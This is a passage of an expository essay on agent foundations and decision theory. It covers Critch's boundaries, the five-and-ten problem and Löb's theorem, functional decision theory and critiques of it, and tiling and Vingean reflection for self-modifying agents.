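The primes mark the next moment, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another. Infiltration is therefore how much knowing the environment would help us predict the system's next state if we already knew its present state, including the boundary. Critch averages these quantities over time or takes the largest value. He also requires the boundary and viscera to carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all these features, including the process itself.

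Aguilera and colleagues' first result does not affect this definition. If the inside and outside interact only through the interface in each step, and the noise on each side is independent, both leaks are zero even when the long-run correlations rule out Friston's kind of blanket. Critch also rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy. He argues that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that organisms exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise.

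The measure depends on which histories are likely. In a house that is always dry, no damp can leak into a thermostat's wiring, so a flimsy casing and a sturdy one would have the same infiltration. Telling them apart would require an intervention of the kind Kenton and colleagues use, such as spraying the thermostat with water.

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch argues that utility theory leaves out living systems' need for boundaries and their maintenance of them. His main example is bargaining. Suppose two neighbours can share $100 if they agree on a split, and each values money at its dollar amount. A standard solution, due to John Nash, maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. They split the money equally if both would otherwise get nothing, but if one would get $20 anyway, she gets $60 and the other gets $40.

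The answer depends on this fallback, called the disagreement point. The axioms of utility theory do not supply one, and they leave the zero of each utility function arbitrary. The fallback may not be fixed, since an angry neighbour could follow the other home and break her windows. Critch suggests that boundaries such as walls, skins and borders, and the norms that protect them, help determine the disagreement point by giving each side somewhere safe to return to.

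A commenter replied that Friston and others had long understood the importance of boundaries for living systems. Critch agreed, but said that economics and game theory had not incorporated the idea. His argument shows that bargaining theory needs an additional concept, and a boundary is a plausible candidate. The argument does not rule out representing living things with utility functions, because a utility function can assign a high value to an intact skin.

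### Thermostats and candles

These theories make little use of a thermostat's casing. Friston's Markov blanket consists of the temperature reading and the heater, and influence runs only one way around the loop. In Aguilera and colleagues' weakly coupled systems, a one-way loop has an approximate Markov blanket but fails the symmetry requirement. So having the right kind of boundary does not imply that the thermostat acts as if it were reducing free energy.

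A thermostat has almost no semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, because the device survives if someone scrambles its readings, even though the room may freeze. The result could change if the system is the whole house, since frozen pipes burst. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention that one could also scramble the correlations between parts of a system. The link between the sensor and the rooms would then matter to the house's survival.

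Critch's definition is harder to apply. A thermostat does nothing to repair itself, so in the ordinary sense it does not perpetuate its boundary. But his mathematical version requires only that a rule predict the system well and that the system's behaviour not undermine the rule. A thermostat could meet both conditions for years, and so could a rock, because Critch counts any function of the right form as a decision rule, including "stay as you are".

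A candle flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick as fuel and burns to produce more heat. The flame keeps a recognisable shape although the gas in it is constantly replaced. Its boundary is hard to specify because a fixed set of molecules soon leaves the flame, and a fixed region of space stops matching it when it flickers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the boundary between system and environment is fixed, and leave growing systems to later work.

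On a broad reading of the free energy principle, like the one in Kirchhoff's 2018 paper, a flame with a Markov blanket would be a rudimentary agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test would probably group the flame with the hurricane. If we swap candles between similar rooms, they burn just as well, because their flames don't use any information about the particular room. A bacterium swimming towards food, however, would do worse if we scrambled what it senses.

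## Agents that can predict their own choices

An agent that models itself may work out what it will choose before it chooses, because its own choice is one more fact about the world. This poses a problem that doesn't arise for a bacterium, which can swim towards food without any idea of what it will do next.

### Acts with probability zero

Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by conditioning on it. If the agent is sure that it will not perform the act, the conditional probabilities are 0/0, so the act's expected utility is undefined.

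*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of Eve, an evidential agent who faces Newcomb's problem. If Eve starts out certain that she will take both boxes, she cannot evaluate taking one, so she excludes that option and takes both. If she starts out certain that she will take one, she takes one. In both cases she does what she expected to do, whatever is in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with noticing in 1977 that such an agent could end up doing anything.

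It is hard to keep a Bayesian agent from being certain of its own choice, because the usual axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and an agent's program and input logically determine its output. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know what it will do. Real agents cannot work out every logical truth, but they may still work out what they will choose.

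If an agent is slightly uncertain about its choice, the ratio is defined but can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, which is worth 10. The right path is shorter and would be worth 12 to an undamaged robot, but the robot would take it only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably crash, which is worth 0. The robot's expected value conditional on going right is therefore about 0, so it goes left. It never finds out that the right path is better, because it evaluates going right only for the case in which it is damaged.

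### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem, where it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, A and U, each of which can refer to the other's source code.

```
A():  search for a long but limited time for a proof of
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
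      where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if a proof turns up in which x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent chooses between $5 and $10, and the universe pays out the amount it takes. If the agent's search for proofs is long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better and to take the $10 by default.

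The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If we can prove in such a system that a proof of P would make P true, then we can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable, and together these give a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S, and P follows.

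In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5. (If it finds some other proof with x > y first, it also returns 5.)
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In logic, "X → Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false, so the second half of P is true simply because "A() = 10" is false.
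5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent has the source code of both programs and can prove step 5 for itself.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Strictly, the agent's search has a limit, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Every step is valid and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't help, because the long search led the agent to this proof.

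The program may look rigged, because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that accepts any proof about what both actions yield and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it soon proves the obvious facts about U and takes the $10. However, spurious proofs can be short too. Replacing U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the obvious facts take longer to prove but hardly lengthens the spurious proofs, so the shortest proof may then be spurious.

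People take the $10 without difficulty. Someone who knows she will take it may think she would "have to be blind" to take the $5. This prediction is absurd, but it does no harm because she is avoiding the worse option. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option.

### Keeping the agent unsure

One repair adds a new first step to the agent's program. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This blocks the spurious proof. Half of that proof shows that if the agent takes the $10, the universe returns 0, but the code of U shows that it returns 10. Since it can't return both, the agent can prove that it will not take the $10. If the first step searches for slightly longer proofs than the second, the agent finds this proof and takes the $10, which contradicts what it proved. So if its axioms are consistent, no spurious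 proof is short enough for the second step to find. The agent takes the $10 by default and never uses the new rule.

The rule in effect builds in Rabinowicz's weak thesis, that an agent who is still choosing gives none of its options probability 0 or 1. The rule also makes errors dangerous, because a robot will drive off a bridge if a mistaken axiom implies that it won't.

The rule also doesn't help much if something else can predict the agent. Suppose an accurate predictor tells the agent what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this cannot happen if the agent always does the opposite, because the predictor must then be either wrong or silent. If the agent sometimes does as predicted, the predictor can steer it by choosing which prediction to reveal. The agent's only defence is to choose in advance how it will respond to each prediction it might hear.

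Another fix is random exploration. The agent acts at random a small fraction of the time, without being able to foresee when, and learns from the results. This works well in a repeated five-and-ten problem. An agent that picks a note at random one time in a hundred soon learns what each note is worth. It takes the $5 about once in 200 rounds, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents a round.

But exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, but would not hire an agent whose policy is to steal.

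In Newcomb's problem, the same mistake costs an exploring agent almost a million dollars a round. Suppose the predictor can forecast the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that usually takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000, and on the rare rounds when it randomly takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000. It learns that taking both pays more, and switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 a round. When it randomly takes only the opaque box, it now gets nothing, so further exploration gives it no reason to switch back.

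### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The function takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent should then ask which output of that function would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. They say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A predictor with a good model of the agent depends on the agent's decision function in the same way. A coincidental match does not involve this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris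 would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

A causal decision theorist picks the act

arg max_a E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x),

where V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" is an intervention in a causal graph. The FDT rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = arg max_a E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of dependencies, including dependencies on the outputs of mathematical functions. The expression in quotation marks is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of the calculation the agent is doing. The agent can have a variable for the answer before it knows the answer, so this is not circular.

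In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes because an intervention on its physical act does not change the forecast. An FDT agent considers an intervention on the function's output, which changes both the act and the forecast. It therefore calculates the same expected values as an evidential agent and takes one box.

FDT differs from evidential decision theory in the hypothetical smoking lesion problem. Here, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent who enjoys smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute or model her decision function, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever action the function outputs.

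A causal agent updates its probabilities on an observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x to select which output of its decision function to intervene on. The difference matters in a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, a causal or evidential agent sees nothing to gain by paying. The driver foresees this and probably leaves him behind. An FDT agent considers what his function should return for the input "I am in the city", and the driver's forecast depends on that output. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, his expected loss is $10,990 if the function returns "pay" and $990,000 if it returns "keep the money".

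The formula still does not settle every choice. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent picks a whole policy rather than a single act, but *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where a thousand policies tie for best. A thousand identical agents each know their own serial number. If at least one pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000. Each of the best policies has exactly one agent volunteer, so there is one for each serial number, and the formula includes no rule for choosing among them.

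### What if a function returned something else?

A more serious gap is the graph G. A function returns the same output for the same input in every possible world. If the agent's function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. FDT agents must nevertheless work out what would follow. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. When the impossible part is about the output of a fixed computation, decision theorists call the conditional a logical counterfactual.

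The standard theory of counterfactuals does not help an agent choose here, because it makes every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) true, as Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. If whales could not have been fish, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that they would behave just as they do. An agent whose function returns "one box" would likewise find it true both that returning "two boxes" would make it rich and that it would make it poor.

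An agent could have used a different decision function, so Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether it could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it did. This does not work in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine the predictor making its forecast as though that function behaved like the different one, which is the same impossible supposition.

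Yudkowsky and Soares also considered an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's probabilities to represent any logical sentence as true, even a false one. They did not know how to define it, so their formula takes the graph G as given. They say that nobody knows how to construct G from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the need for a theory of counterpossibles as one of the main challenges to FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in favour of FDT, says a full version also needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. According to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, solving only the problem of counterpossibles would give an agent that reliably cooperates only with copies that share its exact source code.

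### Taylor's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2026) disagrees, arguing that the problem of logical counterfactuals is both difficult and philosophical. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would be very useful, but none of them can say how to get it there. Taylor also makes the stronger claim that the problem is not well posed, because the counterfactuals that FDT requires do not exist. In her view, the theory is therefore ill-defined and no one can adequately formalise it. She criticises the 2017 formula, not related proposals such as updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that its earlier self would have chosen.

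Taylor starts with a consistent mathematical theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, that can express statements about computer programs. If a program halts with a certain output, T proves that it does. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program halts when it does not, or that it returns something other than its actual output. A supposition that plainly implies one of these also counts.

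Let M be the agent's decision program, and suppose that it returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem. We can prove this in T by tracing the program step by step. We can also prove in T that a program has only one output for each input. Adding the supposition that M returns "two boxes" therefore gives a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full.

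We could weaken T until the contradiction goes away, but the axioms do not determine what to give up. Suppose M returns "one box" because it has calculated that 990,000, the expected value of taking one box, is greater than 11,000, the expected value of taking both. We could imagine M returning the other output because this comparison came out the other way. The same error might then occur in every computer in the world, only in the agent's, or only in the agent's and the predictor's. FDT needs the last of these, but arithmetic gives no reason to choose it over the others. A fault in the agent's computer alone is easy to imagine, but it would leave the forecast unchanged, and the agent would take both boxes, as causal decision theorists advise.

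The formula gives a definite answer once someone supplies the graph G, so "ill-defined" is slightly too strong. Causal decision theory also needs a graph, but we can test a causal graph by experiment, for example by forcing a heater on and watching the temperature. Nobody can similarly force a function to return something it does not return.

### Possible replies

Yudkowsky and Soares had already offered a partial defence in 2017. They argued that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. They also argued that FDT agents need only a narrow class of counterpossibles, about how someone's prediction would change if the agent's own function had a different output, and that people seem to handle these fairly well. This shows that useful heuristics exist, but it is weaker evidence that there are correct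 answers for them to approximate. A mathematician who assumes that a conjecture is false wants to deduce consequences, and welcomes a contradiction because it proves the conjecture. The agent in the five-and-ten problem also deduces consequences, but this leads it to take $5 instead of $10.

A second defence gives up the general theory but keeps its aims. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT may be under-defined but argues that we can build well-defined variants that achieve what it was meant to. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing intervention on a logical variable, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example. Both posts predate Taylor's. A variant that works for a particular class of problems would be useful, but it would not refute her claim about the general formula.

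Perhaps the agent should leave itself out of its model. In the story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a delivery robot launches pizzas through an asteroid belt. A customer sues because the pizza took an hour, and uses a simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a full simulation would include its own programming, and so would never show it choosing the other route. The judge accepts the simpler simulation, which every delivery robot uses to plan. The starting velocity is a free input in that simulation, so the customer can change it without supposing anything impossible.

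AIXI avoids the problem this way, and it seems a good account of how people take the $10. It is less helpful in Newcomb's problem, where we can remove the agent from the model in two ways. If we remove only the agent's body, the forecast stays fixed and the agent should take both boxes. If we also remove the predictor's calculation and put the same free input in both places, the agent should take only one. This second option requires us to decide that the two calculations are instances of the same function, which is the information that G was supposed to contain. In doing so, we redraw the agent's boundary around a computation that happens in two places.

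Agents can also be designed never to consider what would follow from a different output. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Such a program searches simultaneously for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect, and acts on whichever it finds first. In one version, "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and "I should defect" means that a proof that the opponent defects comes before any proof that the program itself defects. This program cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against an opponent that always defects, but fails to exploit one that always cooperates. Unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, it has no default action, so it runs forever if it finds neither proof. In *From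 modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander objects to default actions partly because they require an arbitrary limit on the search. But the programmer has to write the two conditions by hand, whereas a general decision theory would have to derive them from the agent's goals.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. But they think the problem remains, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and we can't yet write down what it is.

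Defending FDT as a general theory would require a procedure for finding G. Given the agent's program and a description of the world, the procedure would have to determine what changes with the program's output and what stays the same. It should find that the forecast changes in Newcomb's problem and that the lesion does not change in the smoking case, without being told which of them is a prediction. Its answer should not depend on how the code is written, so in the five-and-ten problem an agent that takes the $10 should still get $10 if the universe is replaced by an equivalent but more complicated one. The procedure would also have to handle predictors that are right only 99 times in 100, and ones that work from a rough description of the program instead of a copy. Because no experiment can produce an output that the function does not give, FDT's defenders would also need a reason to think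 the procedure's answers are correct, other than that agents who use them get rich.

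## Whether an agent would keep its own decision rule

An agent that can predict its own choices may also be able to change how it makes them. A robot can edit its program, and a person can sign a contract or train herself into a habit. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using the rule to decide whether to replace it would keep it. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) criticize causal decision theory for failing this test.

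### Plans, second thoughts and rules

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best, unless it learns something the plan did not allow for. Someone who resolves on Monday to skip dessert on Friday but then orders it is dynamically inconsistent. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute" choosers, who stick to a plan because they have adopted it. A resolute chooser could still be reflectively inconsistent, since she might give up her rule if a millionaire paid people to do so. Conversely, an agent that cares only about today may break yesterday's plan without seeing any reason to change how it will choose tomorrow.

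Ratifiability, which Jeffrey added to his theory in 1983, applies to a single choice. An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. If an agent has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, but changing her mind and taking both would be worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Yet an agent that follows causal decision theory would often pay beforehand to become a one-boxer, even though it will stand by two-boxing once it faces the boxes.

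### Rewriting before the forecast

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday and that it will face the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday it can still rewrite its program. Doing so will affect what the predictor finds, so the agent can count the effect on the forecast as a consequence of its act.

The causal agent expects $990,000 if it becomes a one-boxer and $11,000 if it stays a two-boxer. These are the values an evidential agent assigns to one-boxing and two-boxing. The causal agent will therefore rewrite itself to one-box, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

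Suppose instead that the predictor examined the agent on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change that forecast, so the usual causal argument for taking both boxes also applies to choosing a program. The best program, as the agent sees it on Monday, takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after the rewriting and both boxes if it did so before, even if the predictor is equally accurate in both cases. Writers on LessWrong call this rule "son-of-CDT". It may likewise cooperate with later copies of itself but will not cooperate with a twin that already exists.

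The argument from self-modification therefore supports FDT less than it seems to. It shows that a causal agent would abandon its rule, but an agent free to install any rule would not install FDT, which takes one box in both cases.

Evidential decision theory gives the right sort of answer in Newcomb's problem without any rewriting, but in other problems an evidential agent would want to change its decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, both causal and evidential agents see only a loss of $10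 and refuse, so either would want to bind itself to paying before the toss. An updateless agent pays because it judges each response by the probabilities it started with.

### When an updateless agent keeps its rule

Demski and colleagues say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it. They prove tiling results for two versions of updateless decision theory.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at the outset. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's expected payoff depends only on the outward behaviour its policy produces, once any self-modification is taken into account. Every policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise agents could receive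 higher payoffs just for changing their rules.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. The calculation is also very large. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are over a million policies, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's earlier, smaller self has to compare them.

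In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time, which can lead to a worse combination of responses than it would choose all at once. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and someone wipes its memory of the first press but tells it which press it is making. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other press is green with probability p, then green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is below one third. It could therefore end up with $5, and would have preferred to be rewritten to press green both times.

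The simplest theorem for this version assumes there are no such traps, so the agent trusts itself mostly because the theorem assumes its choices are good. In a better theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will come from its rule, but not what they will be. However, each rewrite can change only one response, and the agent must expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best choice available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last requirement. If the agent underrates its later choice by at most ε, no rewrite can look more than ε better than leaving the rule alone. The error stops mattering only if it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all possible rewrites together.

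### Approving a successor

Even an agent with a good decision rule may want a faster or cleverer successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning about successors, which they name Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argue that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, it would already be as clever as the successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to a driver who plans her route to a new city but not each step she will take there.

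Ordinary expected utility theory cannot represent this sort of trust, because an agent that is certain of every logical truth and knows that its successor will choose optimally also knows what the successor will choose. Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that reason by formal proof. They doubt that real agents will rely on proofs alone, but consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

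Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found the main difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It arises when an agent must prove that an action is safe before taking it, and considers building a successor with the same proof system and the same requirement.

1. The agent knows that the successor will do b only if there is a proof that b is safe.
2. To conclude that b will be safe, the agent needs the principle "if there is a proof that b is safe, then b is safe".
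3. By Löb's theorem, its proof system can prove this principle only if it can already prove that b is safe.

So the agent would have to check every action the successor might take, which is the work it wanted to delegate. It can't avoid this by using a proof system that proves that all its own proofs are correct. Such a system would prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

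An agent can trust a system weaker than its own. If it uses arithmetic plus an axiom that whatever arithmetic proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses arithmetic alone. A designer could allow for ten generations by stacking more axioms of this kind, but each generation would be weaker than the last, and the tenth successor could not approve a successor as strong as itself.

### The partial solutions

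One way to keep the chain going is "Marcello's waterfall", an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each can prove that the next is trustworthy. This approach runs into the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some time, and acts only if it can prove that this will happen. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will also act only on such a proof, and that it can trust tomorrow's proofs. It concludes that someone will press the button even if it does not do so today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A deadline would prevent this, because the last version before the deadline could not leave the job to a later one.

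According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs to self-trust make an agent inconsistent, while weaker ones let it put things off indefinitely. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, lists two designs that avoid both problems, a modified waterfall and model polymorphism. Model polymorphism gives the agent a goal such as staying safe for the next κ steps, where κ is a large unspecified number. When a successor proves that something is safe for κ steps, the agent trusts it for only κ − 1 steps, and because this number keeps falling, the agent can't postpone forever.

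Neither design gives an agent ordinary confidence in its own reasoning. For example, suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook, and reads it a week later. It knows it must have proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "this is provable", or "it is provable that this is provable", as though it believed the theorem. That solves the notebook problem but not the original problem of approving a successor.

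A similar problem arises when an agent sees an exact copy of itself settle a hard decision. Copying that decision would save time, but a model-polymorphic agent trusts a copy only about future decisions, so it must redo the calculation. One commenter thought it should redo it. If an agent accepted "I am going to do this, and I only do safe things" as a reason to act, a predictor could get the agent to do anything by announcing that the agent was about to do it. The workshop summary now stipulates that the copy reached its decision without imitating anyone.

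In the oddest case, an agent wants to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future. Waterfall agents avoid this by turning into slightly different agents, but they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. Model polymorphism handles this better.

Demski and Garrabrant note that these results also apply only to agents that look for an option that meets some threshold, not to agents that look for the best one. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, takes a more practical approach and would require each modification to carry a proof, so that things can be proved about a self-modifying system. This seems promising for properties that someone can specify in advance, but the original obstacle would return if the system could also replace its proof checker with an equally powerful one. Probabilistic reasoning may offer a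 way around the obstacle, and logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims, do have a form of trust in their later beliefs.

### Is reflective consistency a test of rationality?

The case for the test is that a rule which recommends its own replacement seems to undermine itself. The causal agent on Monday would pay up to $979,000 for a rewrite that would not benefit an agent already disposed to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any of us would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They find it strange to think that we should hide the correct theory of rationality from our children. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a theorem for the claim in its title. If the theorem holds, reflective stability could provide some of the support for expected utility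 maximisation that Savage's axioms provide.

A decision rule can pass this test without being rational. For example, "Always take the left-hand box, and never change this rule" passes. Reflective consistency is therefore at most necessary for a rule to be rational, and causal decision theorists deny that it is necessary.

Their reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) develops it with a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which specifies which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. In chess the aim is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would do worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. Causal decision theory is a criterion,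 and it applies to procedures and dispositions as well as acts. By that criterion, Monday's rewriting can be right and taking one box on Wednesday wrong, without contradiction.

MacAskill also points out that the best decision procedure depends on the world. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, it would be better to follow another procedure. FDT's supporters call such a world unfair because its penalties depend on how agents think. MacAskill objects that they have not defined a fair problem. Demski and colleagues partly answer him by defining a fair problem as one where payoffs depend only on what a policy does. Under this definition, Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent would take. But causal decision theorists need not accept that a rule should be judged by its results in fair problems if those results include the contents of a box that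 the choice can no longer affect.

### Blackmail, bombs and fathers

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz argues that FDT gives "insane" advice to people already in trouble. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not among your options.

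He accepts that an engineer trying to build a successful agent might ask which rule earns the most over a lifetime, and that selfish agents might do better with FDT by that measure. But he thinks it fairer to compare rules across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and causal agents usually win that comparison. He also suggests that the engineer could change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so blackmailers would leave it alone. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

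In another of his cases, a reflectively consistent rule leaves the agent badly off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. If he and his father each had the chance to replace FDT, it would also recommend against switching rules and remaining childless, because his father would have done the same. He would therefore keep FDT even though following it makes him miserable. An engineer choosing a rule for him after his birth would have chosen a different one.

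In MacAskill's best-known example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and you will never meet another predictor. Under FDT, you should take Left. This violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that you should take the best option if you know for certain what each one will bring.

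In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski defends taking Left because that policy does best under the probabilities that define the problem. Before the prediction, even if death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs almost $100. MacAskill answers that judging by prior probabilities is absurd, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but finds she prefers hummus should choose hummus. That objection fails because "choose whichever you turn out to like" was the best policy from the start. The bomb is a harder case because the best policy requires a terrible act.

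A causal agent would also commit itself to Left if it could do so before the prediction. The disagreement is about an agent that had no such chance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a rule should not be faulted for leading to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Christopher Meacham, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), suggests rejecting that principle, which he thinks has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) describes a case where the optimal act is causally dominated, meaning some other act does better whatever the state of the world.

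More recent writers have tried to separate the two questions. In the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one position is that decision theory concerns which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A respondent calls this tendentious because it settles the dispute by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment, which seems the most useful reading. Anyone who builds an agent that can rewrite itself needs to know whether its rule will last, and reflective consistency bears directly on that. It is a much weaker guide for a person who is facing a bomb and has made no commitment.

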